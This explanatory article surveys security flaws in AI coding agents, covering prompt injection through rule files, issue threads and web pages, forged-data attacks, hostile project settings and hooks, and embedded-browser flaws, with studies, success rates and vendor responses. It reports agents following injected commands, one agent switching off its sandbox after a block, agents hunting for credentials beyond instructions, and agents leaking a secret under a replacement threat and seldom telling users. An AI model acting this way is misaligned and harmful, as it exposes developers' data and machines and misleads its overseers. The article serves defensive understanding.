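# Security flaws in AI coding agents, and what vendors owe defenders before release

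## What an AI coding agent can do, and why that makes it a target

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call outside services to do programming work. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. A developer types a request in ordinary language and the agent works through it, sometimes in dozens of separate actions, usually on the developer's own computer. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used a coding agent every day at work.

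Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide AI coding tools into three generations. From 2020, the tools completed the line a programmer was typing. From 2022, they answered questions in a chat window, and the programmer copied out whatever looked useful. Since 2024, they have acted by themselves. With the older tools, nothing ran until a person accepted it or pasted it in, but an agent takes most steps without waiting for anyone. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, point out that an attacker who manipulates a chatbot gets harmful text, which the user can still reject, while one who manipulates a coding agent can run commands with the developer's privileges.

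### The working loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, checks its permissions and carries out its actions. The definition in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires four elements: a loop, a set of tools, a way to manage what the model sees, and some control over what it may do. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 harnesses and describes the following five-stage loop.

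1. The harness gathers context. It assembles the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, instruction files from the project, the conversation so far and the user's request.
2. The model proposes an action, such as reading a file, changing some lines of code or running a command.
3. A check allows the action or blocks it.
4. The harness carries out the action.
5. The result, for instance the contents of the file or the error message from the command, returns as new context, and the loop starts again.

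Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that after each action, the harness in OpenAI's tool appends the output to the earlier prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request, and an agent could make hundreds of requests before that happens. The loop is simple enough that the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) implements it in 18 lines of code. Those lines offer no protection, so any safety the product has must come from the check in step 3, the limits on the tools, or the model's own judgment.

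Vendors build the check in layers. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, Claude Code first compares a proposed action with fixed patterns, then has a language model rate its risk, and then may show the user an approval prompt asking for permission. Codex applies written rules, scripts that run before the action, a model that reviews the action and blocks it if the review itself fails, and a sandbox enforced by the operating system. The settings determine how much a human is involved. Anthropic's documentation, *How Claude Code works*, describes a manual mode that asks before every file edit and shell command, and an auto mode in which software reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Recent versions start in auto mode, so a developer who keeps the default settings won't see most of the agent's actions before they happen.

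An AI coding agent can access roughly everything that the developer using it can. Anthropic says Claude Code can access the project's files and version history, and run any command the user could run in a terminal. On a programmer's machine, that access tends to include private source code, login keys for other servers and credentials for cloud accounts. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so the user can undo a bad edit, but these copies can't undo a sent message or a change to a remote database.

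### Who wrote the text that the agent reads

A developer downloads an open-source project, finds that one of its tests fails, and gives a coding agent a harmless request: "fix the failing tests". Anthropic uses this request as an example and breaks the work into six steps. The table below follows those steps and shows who wrote each piece of text. The division between trusted and untrusted text comes from *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026).

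| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Standing instructions, descriptions of built-in tools | The vendor |
| | A project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | The project's contributors |
| The user makes the request | "Fix the failing tests" | The user |
| The agent runs the tests and reads the output | Error messages and anything else the tests print | The project's code and the packages it loads |
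| It searches for the relevant files | File names and matching lines | The project's contributors |
| It reads those files | Code and comments | The project's contributors |
| It edits them | The proposed change and a confirmation | The model and the harness |
| It runs the tests again | Fresh output | The project's code, with the model's change |

The user wrote four words, but nearly everything specific to the task came from people the user has never met. The agent could not do the job without reading that material. Bouras and colleagues count only the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. They treat everything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted, including the instruction file. The harness loads that file so that the agent can follow the developer's own conventions, but in a downloaded project a stranger wrote it.

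Running a project's tests, as in the example, creates a second risk because it executes the project's code. A malicious project can do harm at that point even if the model behaves perfectly. A person who runs the tests by hand takes the same risk, but with an agent, text in a comment or an error message can also lead to action.

The list of entry points grows when the agent works beyond one folder. Zhu and colleagues add the descriptions that come with outside tools, the agent's stored memory, and the external services it consults. An attacker needs very little to use them. At the lowest of the three capability levels that Maloyan and Namiot define, the attacker has no access to any private system and can only put content where an agent may find it, such as in a code comment, a bug report on a public project, or a web page.

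### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in something the model reads, and that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Bouras and colleagues open with a version of the failing-test job. An attacker has altered a file that the tests use, so that the test output includes an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the build can be repaired by putting a new key in a certain source file. The attacker supplied that key, and if the agent complies, the attacker can forge login tokens for the finished application. Nothing in the notice resembles a classic attack, because editing ordinary source files is the agent's job.

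Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. He distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, in which the user talks a model into producing something its vendor forbids.

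In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that the two attacks differ in the way that matters most for defence. A programmer can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the user's request, the vendor's rules and the stranger's comment as a single sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text) and predicts the next token.

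Harnesses do label the text they give a model. In Codex, Bolin explains, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight it should have. Vendors also train models to respect these rankings, but a label only influences the model's prediction and doesn't stop lower-ranked text from influencing it too. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and found that their internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a passage sounds than on its label. They did not probe the largest commercial models in this way, so it is unclear how far those share the weakness.

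David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully remove the problem, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party manipulates into using them on its behalf. A coding agent fits this description closely because the harness holds the developer's privileges and the model chooses what to use them on. Even if the problem can't be fully removed, successful attacks could become rare. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that in a test it had commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation. He also described an attack he could not see any such mode catching, in which a project's instructions for running the tests begin with fetching some files through a helper program that steals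 data. Plenty of honest projects have a similar setup step, so to refuse this one, the agent would need information about the helper that isn't in the text.

### Three conditions for stealing data

An injected instruction does damage only if the agent has the means to carry it out. For theft, Willison names three conditions that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
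- a way to communicate with the outside that can carry the data away.

He argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it out. The transfer may not be obvious, because a web address can contain stolen text. The text goes out when the agent requests that address, a program automatically loads an image from it, or the user clicks a link to it.

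The failing-test job meets all three conditions unless someone has removed one. The developer's keys are on the machine, the project comes from a stranger, and a terminal with a network connection can send data anywhere. Connecting more services makes it easier to combine all three by accident. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to outside tools and data. Willison points to a GitHub connector that met all three conditions by itself, because it could read bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where others could see them.

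The theft requires all the conditions, so removing any one prevents it, even when the model follows the injected instructions. Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest to cut, but cutting it limits a coding agent, which uses the network to install packages and read documentation. The rule applies only to data theft, because an attacker can plant a forged key in the source code or delete a database without an outward channel.

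### Remote code execution and how the industry records flaws

The most serious outcome is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine. With most software, the attacker must find a bug that turns data into running code. A coding agent already has a tool for running commands, so the attacker only needs to get the agent to use it, or to change a setting that makes something else run. Bouras and colleagues report a flaw in Cursor where injected text caused the agent to create a configuration for an MCP connection, which led to remote code execution. According to Liu and colleagues, one message in a public Slack channel was enough if the user asked the agent for a summary. Other flaws bypass the model. Liu and colleagues describe one in Claude Code where a poisoned configuration file ran code before the developer had seen the dialog asking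 whether to trust the project.

The Cursor flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54135 in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much harm follows. A high score is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

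Most entries of this kind start when an outsider finds a flaw and must decide whom to tell. Coordinated disclosure means reporting it privately to the vendor and publishing it after a fix or an agreed delay, so that users can update before attackers learn the method. This depends on the vendor regarding the behaviour as a flaw, which it may not do with prompt injection. When Google released its Antigravity coding tool in November 2025, one researcher reported a way to steal data through hidden instructions. According to Willison, Google flagged the report as intended behaviour. Google's own page listed data theft and code execution by prompt injection as known issues that it was working to fix, which made them ineligible for its rewards. CVE counts are therefore a poor way to compare the safety of agents, because they depend partly on what each vendor agrees to call a vulnerability.

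All of these are flaws in the tool. Sun and colleagues measured a different problem, the insecure code that an agent may write into a project.

### Two ways to engage defenders before release

Calls for vendors to "engage defenders before release" can mean either of two things. One is that independent researchers, hired testers or customers' security teams attack the agent before it ships, and the vendor fixes the flaws they find. This protects the people who will install the agent. Anthropic's figure of 720 attempts comes from a similar outside test, which a firm called Trajectory Labs ran on scenarios Anthropic had not seen. However, that test used the publicly available versions of Claude Code and Codex, so it came after release.

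The other is early defender access, which means letting vetted security teams use a powerful model before the public can, or with fewer restrictions. The teams use it to find and repair faults in software other than the vendor's own product, such as browsers and operating systems, before attackers have a model as good. Most of the benefit goes to people who may never use a coding agent. A vendor can do either without the other. It might give security teams months with a new model before anyone outside the company has attacked the harness that will ship around it, or it might test the harness thoroughly and then release the model to defenders and attackers on the same day.

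## Hostile text that the agent takes for instructions

An agent can encounter hostile text in almost anything it reads. The simplest places are READMEs and code comments. The agent looks for guidance in both, so an instruction there doesn't seem out of place. It also reads text that a person would barely glance at, such as file names. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in the Windsurf editor (CVE-2025-36730) in which the harness copied file names into the model's prompt. An attacker could write an instruction as a file name and get data off the machine without the user doing anything.

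Rule files (project instruction files such as AGENTS.md) are a better place for an attacker to plant instructions than text the agent might never read. The harness loads them when the session starts, and puts them where the model's instructions normally appear. In 2025 the firm Pillar Security described this attack as the Rules File Backdoor, and Maloyan and Namiot list the rule files of Cursor and GitHub Copilot as targets. Poisoned rules can do harm without running anything on the developer's machine. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of attackers using them to make agents write insecure code, which later harms whoever uses the finished program.

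An issue thread is the public discussion under a bug report. On an open-source project, anyone with an account can usually post in one, and a comment can include text that the web page hides but the agent's tool returns. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of a routine report about a failed login that contains a hidden instruction for the agent to list the developer's login keys. If the agent handles new issues automatically in a build pipeline (the jobs that test and publish software), there may be no developer watching.

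Outside tools give the agent text to read, both in their descriptions and in the results they return. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 30+ Flaws in AI Coding Tools Enabling Data Theft* (2025) lists several ways to exploit this. A malicious publisher can write instructions into a tool's description, or change the tool after the user has approved it. A legitimate tool can also deliver hostile text if it fetches content from a place the attacker can write to. The article also mentions links that users paste into the conversation, and text containing characters that people can't see but a model can process.

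Liu and colleagues report that hidden instructions on a website could also make the agent in Cursor versions before 2.0 run commands on the developer's machine without approval (CVE-2026-31854). A CVE entry like this shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

### "Your AI, My Shell"

In the spring and summer of 2025, Liu and colleagues measured how often poisoned rule files worked. They built 314 payloads (pieces of injected text) from the Linux commands in Atomic Red Team, a public library of commands that security teams run to check whether their defences notice an attack. The payloads covered 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Most payloads only described an action, such as creating a new user account, and left the agent to work out the command. The researchers removed words like "steal" and "adversary" from the descriptions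 and used a standard template to present each action as a mandatory first step for debugging.

The researchers put the payloads into five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each file with a real open-source project. They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, both set to run commands without asking the user. In each test, their software opened a project in the editor, asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran. The software allowed three minutes per test.

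The table gives the results for one of the projects, which was written in TypeScript. In Auto mode, Cursor chooses the model itself.

| Editor | Model | Successful payloads, out of 314 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Claude in Cursor but better in Copilot. For both models, changing the editor made more difference than changing the model. An injection rate measured on a model alone is therefore weak evidence about a product that uses it. Both editors are closed source, and the study doesn't identify what Copilot did differently.

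On the other four projects, the researchers tested only Cursor's Auto mode. Across all five, attacks on it succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. Payloads that explored the system succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those that sought credentials and 55.6% for those that sent data out, although the last group had only nine payloads. Exploring may succeed more often because it looks like ordinary work, since agents constantly list folders and search for files.

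The scoring was fairly generous, since an attack counted as successful if the agent ran the target command, even if the command didn't achieve its purpose. The researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that their software had classified 99.1% correctly. About a tenth of the successful attacks had not fully carried out the intended action.

Some agents also went beyond the attacker's instructions. When a payload asked for Amazon cloud credentials, Cursor in Auto mode searched the whole disk for the folders that usually hold them, then just users' home folders, and then listed the contents of the likely one. Conventional malware follows a script and may fail on a machine with an unexpected layout, but here the attacker didn't need to know the layout.

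In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, the researchers varied the wording of the user's request and the template. The request had little effect, with between 15 and 19 payloads succeeding whether the user mentioned the rule file or asked for something unrelated, like a new README. The template mattered much more. When it kept the "mandatory" label and dropped the mention of debugging, 17 payloads succeeded, but when debugging was the only justification, none did. Each test ran only once, so a difference of two or three payloads means little, but a drop from 17 to zero is hard to attribute to chance. These agents seem to have obeyed because the file labeled the step compulsory, and didn't need a good reason for it.

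The researchers also tried a version for agents that can't run terminal commands directly. It told the agent to write the commands into a program file and then run that file. In 277 of 314 tests, the agent produced a file containing malicious patterns from the payload. Blocking terminal commands would therefore not have been enough, because a developer could later run the same commands as part of the project.

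These rates come from 2025 products in a permissive configuration. With approval prompts on, a user could have stopped at least some of the commands, and a rule file probably carries more authority than a comment or web page. But the payloads were blunt, and a real attacker would disguise them better. Liu and colleagues repeat the range of 41% to 84% in their 2026 article without testing newer versions, so it should not be read as a current failure rate for Cursor or Copilot.

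### Where "over 85%" comes from

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot reported an even higher figure. According to their abstract, attack success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85% when the attacks are adaptive, meaning that the attacker studies a defence and adjusts the attack until it gets through. They call the work a meta-analysis of 78 studies, which may give the impression that they averaged success rates measured by 78 teams.

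Maloyan and Namiot selected 78 studies through a literature search. Some present attacks, some propose defences and some are benchmarks. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments of their own and took their attack and defence figures mainly from three sources. Two quite different measurements in the paper are both about 85%.

Nasr and colleagues attacked programs that scan text for injections. The six programs in the review's table had all reported bypass rates below 12%, but adaptive attacks got past them 78% to 93% of the time, or about 86% on average. This is a useful warning about security claims that rest on a fixed list of known attacks, but it describes a scanner facing an attacker who uses automated search. In a coding agent, the same text would still have to get past the model's training, the permission check and perhaps a sandbox before it did any damage.

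The other comes from MCPSecBench, a benchmark for attacks on MCP connections. It found that more than 85% of its attacks compromised at least one major platform, and the review's conclusion uses "85%+" in this sense. The figure can't be read as a failure rate for each platform. Suppose there are ten attacks and five platforms, and each platform is vulnerable to a different pair of attacks. The benchmark would report 100%, because every attack compromised at least one platform, even though each platform resisted eight of the ten attacks.

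The review also misreports "Your AI, My Shell" by giving data theft the highest success rate, at 84%, and attempts to keep access the lowest, at 41%. In the original, those are the highest and lowest rates across editors, models and projects, and sending data out was the least successful category.

Maloyan and Namiot rate Claude Code's overall vulnerability as low and Cursor's as critical, mostly based on product features. They rated Claude Code well partly because it required users to confirm tool actions, but that is out of date now that recent versions start in auto mode.

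### Forging the origin of a message

Some newer models have become much better at ignoring plain orders from strangers. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 ordinary injections on an agent running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. About two (0.2%) worked, although the agent had no protection beyond the model's own training. The tasks were simulated office jobs such as handling email and bank payments, and the hostile text arrived in tool results, so the figure isn't comparable with the rates for rule files. It is consistent with Anthropic's result of no successes in 720 attempts.

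The same agent failed in 49.1% of 108 tests when the attacker gave no orders and forged data instead. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. It exploits the fact that a tool result mixes information from different sources. When an agent fetches the comments in a GitHub issue thread, GitHub supplies each author's name and role, and the author supplies the comment. Quotation marks, brackets or line breaks separate these fields. An attacker can only write the comment, but can include punctuation that looks like the end of one comment and the start of another, with a maintainer's name attached. (A maintainer is someone who runs the project.)

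This wouldn't work on an ordinary program, because the tool puts a backslash before each quotation mark in the comment, and any program that reads the format treats such a mark as text. A language model has no such fixed rule. When Choi and colleagues gave six models data in JSON, a common format for structured information, quotation marks with backslashes misled them in 31% to 43% of cases. GPT-5.2 accepted a forged entry in 39% of cases even when the attacker used dollar signs instead of quotation marks.

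The paper expresses the difference from ordinary injection in a formula. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the text that the attacker adds to U. An ordinary injection works if the model behaves as though A were part of I. A data injection works if it behaves as though A were part of T:

LLM(I, (T, U + A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T + A, U))

The instructions are the same on both sides, so a defence that only checks for changes to them has nothing to detect, and the agent goes on doing the job its user asked for.

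Choi and colleagues demonstrated two attacks of this kind on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply the fix that a maintainer recommended in an issue thread. This is a sensible precaution, and the agents generally refused to run a command from an unknown user. But when the unknown user's comment contained a forged comment from the maintainer, the agents accepted the command as the maintainer's and ran it, giving the attacker remote code execution.

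In the other case, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed change to the project and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change includes a fake version of the agent's activity log, which shows that the agent has already fetched the new code and received a harmless edit. The agent reviews the harmless edit, then merges the actual change, which is malicious.

By default, all three agents asked for approval before running a command, but they justified the request with the forged information, so a user who relied on that explanation would have approved. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. The paper gives no success rates for the three coding agents, so these demonstrations show only that the attacks can work on them.

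The researchers also tested seven defences on the simulated office tasks. A scanner for injected instructions flagged none of the 108 attacks. One system, which tracks where every piece of data came from and limits how the agent may use it, stopped them all in its strictest setting, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% without that setting. Another method adds random characters to the names of the data fields so that an attacker can't imitate them. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 28.7%, and the agent could still do 83.3% of its tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank history that the agent was adding up.

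### Trading a secret for help

TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes how the software company AE Studio tested models from 2026 with a more open approach, in which strangers asked for a secret and offered something in return. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service and were instructed to keep a token (a digital key) secret. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get it they first had to post the token and run a setup script.

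In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On ordinary forums, the figures were 2% and 0%. Some agents were warned that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of agents without the warning.

Nobody in this experiment pretended to be the user. An agent could have known who was speaking and still have given the token away, because the forum had something the agent needed to finish the job. Separating trusted and untrusted text better would not be enough to prevent this, because the agent also has to put the rule about the secret above the task.

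The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics, gives the full list, which also includes models from Google, Anthropic and Moonshot AI. A different selection of models could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, connects the leaks to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But the worst performers were also cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol and came from other developers, so a comparison of nine models can't show which of these differences matters.

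Agents rarely told their users what they had done unless asked. TechRadar counts 43 cases in which an agent gave up the token, and the agent mentioned this unprompted in only 8. Agents mentioned running the script unprompted in 15 of 117 cases. When the researchers asked directly, the agents admitted every token leak and 109 of the script runs. Given the percentages, these counts are too high to come from the 181 trials alone, so they presumably include other runs. Even so, a developer who reads only an agent's closing summary would probably miss a leak, but could often discover it by asking.

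### Flaws in built-in browsers

Several coding tools now have a built-in web browser so that the agent can read a page or preview the site it is working on. Researchers at Forever Security found ways to attack the browsers in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. They call the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser trusted like a real one. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) explains that a normal browser doesn't let a page run commands on the computer, doesn't let a local file read other files, and controls the address bar itself. The vendors had loosened their browsers' restrictions to make them useful to the AI, and in each product one of these protections failed.

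Only the attack on Cursor depended on the model following hostile text. The developer saw a page with a "Start setup" button, and the attacker had hidden a command for the agent behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and the result depended on the model. In the test, the command opened the Calculator, but an attacker could have started any program with the developer's privileges.

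In Copilot, a page could control which address the browser displayed, so a fake login page could appear under GitHub's real address. This deceives the user without involving the model's judgment. The attack on Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop begins with a project that looks like a dull financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up according to the README, the agent offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks. That page can then read files anywhere on the disk. Claude Desktop and VS Code restricted the page to the project folder, but not the background scripts it started, and Codex had no restriction. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out. The agent contributed only by following the README as its user had asked, which may not have been a mistake.

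Cursor released a fix on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever reported the flaw, and Copilot also has one. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October, and OpenAI had not replied to a report from July. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports on the grounds that the tool first asks developers whether they trust the project folder, though Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day after Forever's. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that this question protects nobody, because developers can't use an agent in a project they haven't trusted, so everyone says yes.

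## Project settings that run code

Coding tools keep many of their settings in files inside the project folder, so that everyone who downloads the project gets the same setup. Such a file is only a list of names and values, but some of the values are commands that the tool will run. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes several kinds of setting that coding agents read from a project:

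- MCP servers, with the command that starts each one;
- hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session;
- lists of actions that the agent may take without approval;
- environment variables, which are values that programs look up when they run, and which can change the server that the agent contacts.

A team might use a hook to format the code after every edit. The harness runs the hook each time regardless of the model's judgment, so training a model to resist prompt injection gives no protection against a hostile hook. Anyone who can change the settings file can choose the command that the hook runs. Yet *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) points out that developers tend to regard these files as metadata and review them less strictly than code.

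An attacker can trick an agent already working on a project into writing a malicious setting, or put the setting in a project and wait for a developer to open the project.

### Agents that change their own settings

In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot in VS Code needed permission to run a command, but not to create or edit a file in the project. One of those files held the project's VS Code settings, and a single line in it could turn off every approval prompt. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security blog post, shows how an attacker could exploit this (CVE-2025-53773). The attacker could hide instructions in a source file, web page or bug report, telling Copilot to add the line and then run a command. The line took effect immediately, so the command ran without approval. In the demonstrations, the command opened the Calculator or downloaded malware that connected the machine to a remote control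 server. The setting was labelled experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it.

The researcher also tried instructions in invisible characters. These worked several times but were much less reliable, and models often refused them.

Microsoft received the report on 29 June 2025, replied that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in the entry it added to MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) that month. In November, the researcher Ari Marzouk announced in a post collected by Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* that he had bypassed the fix and that Microsoft had released another one (CVE-2025-64660). The Hacker News lists this second flaw under attacks that use a different file, which holds the settings for a multi-folder workspace. The first fix had protected one dangerous file but left others open, and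 Embrace The Red had told Microsoft about more of them. Embrace The Red also warns that developers often use several agents in one project, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection could loosen the restrictions on another.

The Cursor attack that began with a Slack message exploited a similar gap (CVE-2025-54135). Abu (2025) explains in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* that Cursor started any new MCP server as soon as its definition appeared in the settings file. When the agent suggested an edit to that file, Cursor wrote it to disk before the user answered, so the server's command ran even if the user rejected the edit.

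The official description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), adds that Cursor required approval to edit a settings file of this type but not to create one. Projects without an MCP settings file were therefore easier to attack. Cursor's developers merged a fix one day after Abu's team reported the flaw in July 2025. Abu gives the first safe version as 1.3, while INCIBE and Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* give 1.3.9, so relying on the higher number is safer.

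### IDEsaster

In his own study, IDEsaster, Marzouk looked beyond the agents' settings to those of the editors they run in. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for running and testing programs.) ReversingLabs identifies him as a senior security researcher at Microsoft. Over six months he found more than 30 flaws in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. When he published in December 2025, 24 had CVE numbers.

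He looked for attacks in which hostile text takes over the agent, the agent then uses a tool that needs no approval, and that action triggers an ordinary editor feature. The table shows the examples that The Hacker News describes.

| What the agent writes | What the editor does next | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| A data file that refers to a format description at the attacker's web address | Fetches the description, and stolen data goes out with the request | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |
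| A setting that says where to find a helper program, such as Git | Runs the attacker's program instead | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code |
| A workspace file that overrides the settings of several folders | Runs the attacker's code | GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |

These editor features are old. An editor can fetch a format description to check a data file for mistakes, which was safe enough while a developer chose the address. Marzouk argues that vendors left the editor out of their threat models (their statements of which attacks a product should withstand). "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years," he told The Hacker News. Once an agent can write the files, anyone who can inject text into the agent can use the features too.

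The first attack in the table supports him best. The agent only reads one file and writes another, and the editor makes the network request, so a rule that stops the agent from contacting unknown servers wouldn't prevent the attack.

The total of 30 flaws is less useful as a count of separate mistakes. The table contains three attacks but 14 combinations of attack and product, because the same design appears in several tools. Marzouk was most surprised that some attacks worked, with variations, on every product he tested. All three attacks still depend on a successful injection, and the second and third also need the agent to write files without approval, although that was the default for files inside the project.

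### Projects that arrive with hostile settings

Donenfeld and Vanunu, who work at the security firm Check Point, found three ways to attack Claude Code users through a project's settings.

They reported the first flaw in July 2025. Their test project had a hook that opened the Calculator at the start of a session. Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder, in a dialog that mentioned executing files "with your permission". They clicked yes, expecting another question before anything ran, but the Calculator opened immediately. In August, Anthropic replaced the dialog with a more explicit warning.

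The new dialog also warned that the project's MCP settings could run commands. But a project could include another setting that approved all of its MCP servers in advance. When Donenfeld and Vanunu tried this, the command ran before they could read the dialog and opened the Calculator on top of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw (CVE-2025-59536) in September, 19 days after the two reported it.

The third flaw (CVE-2026-21852) could expose the user's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic, without running a command. A project could change the address Claude Code sends requests to, and the tool sent some requests, each containing the key, before the user had answered the dialog. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 5.3 and the other two 8.7. The lower score may understate the harm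 to a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with a stolen key could read files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic blocks direct downloads of such files, but Claude would make a downloadable copy on request.

Donenfeld and Vanunu say that Anthropic fixed the leak in December by holding back all requests until the user accepts the dialog. Adversa AI's May 2026 report *TrustFall* says instead that projects can no longer set the address. If Anthropic only delayed requests, a user who accepted the dialog could still send the key to an attacker.

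The Cursor flaw CVE-2026-26268 allowed both kinds of attack. Git, the program that records a project's versions, has its own hooks. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an agent compromised by prompt injection could write to Git's settings from inside Cursor's sandbox and add a hook. Git would then run the hook outside the sandbox the next time something triggered it.

Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* reports a version of the attack, described by the security firm Novee, that comes with the downloaded project. The attacker hides a second Git repository, containing a hook, inside an ordinary-looking project. If the user's request leads the agent to perform a routine Git operation there, the hook can run. In an article reposted on longform.social, Novee's Levkovich says that this behaviour of Git is well documented, and that the new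 element is an agent using Git on its own. Marzouk makes a similar point about editors. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.5. Hackread gives it a severity of 8.1, while the US National Vulnerability Database gives it 9.9.

### What users agree to when they trust a folder

Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536 made Claude Code wait for the user's answer before starting a project's MCP servers, but a project could still approve its own servers in advance. Adversa AI found that once the user accepted the folder, Claude Code started those servers without asking again. A hostile server could then read any file on the disk that the user could read.

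By then the warning had also become vaguer. Before version 2.1, the dialog said that the project's MCP settings could run code, and let the user trust the folder with MCP disabled. The newer dialog asks "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and doesn't mention MCP. It says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server can reach far beyond the folder.

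Adversa AI found the same behaviour in the terminal versions of Gemini, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In all four tools, the dialog has "yes" selected, so the user only has to press Enter. Gemini CLI warns about the project's MCP servers and lists their names. Cursor's tool warns about the servers without listing them, and Copilot's dialog mentions only the folder. A careful user can check the list, but an attacker can give a server an ordinary-sounding name like "linter".

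Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model. It holds that a user who trusts a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration. By that standard, the earlier flaw counted because it ran code before the user consented, but this one doesn't, since the code runs afterwards. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may define its threat model this way, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention.

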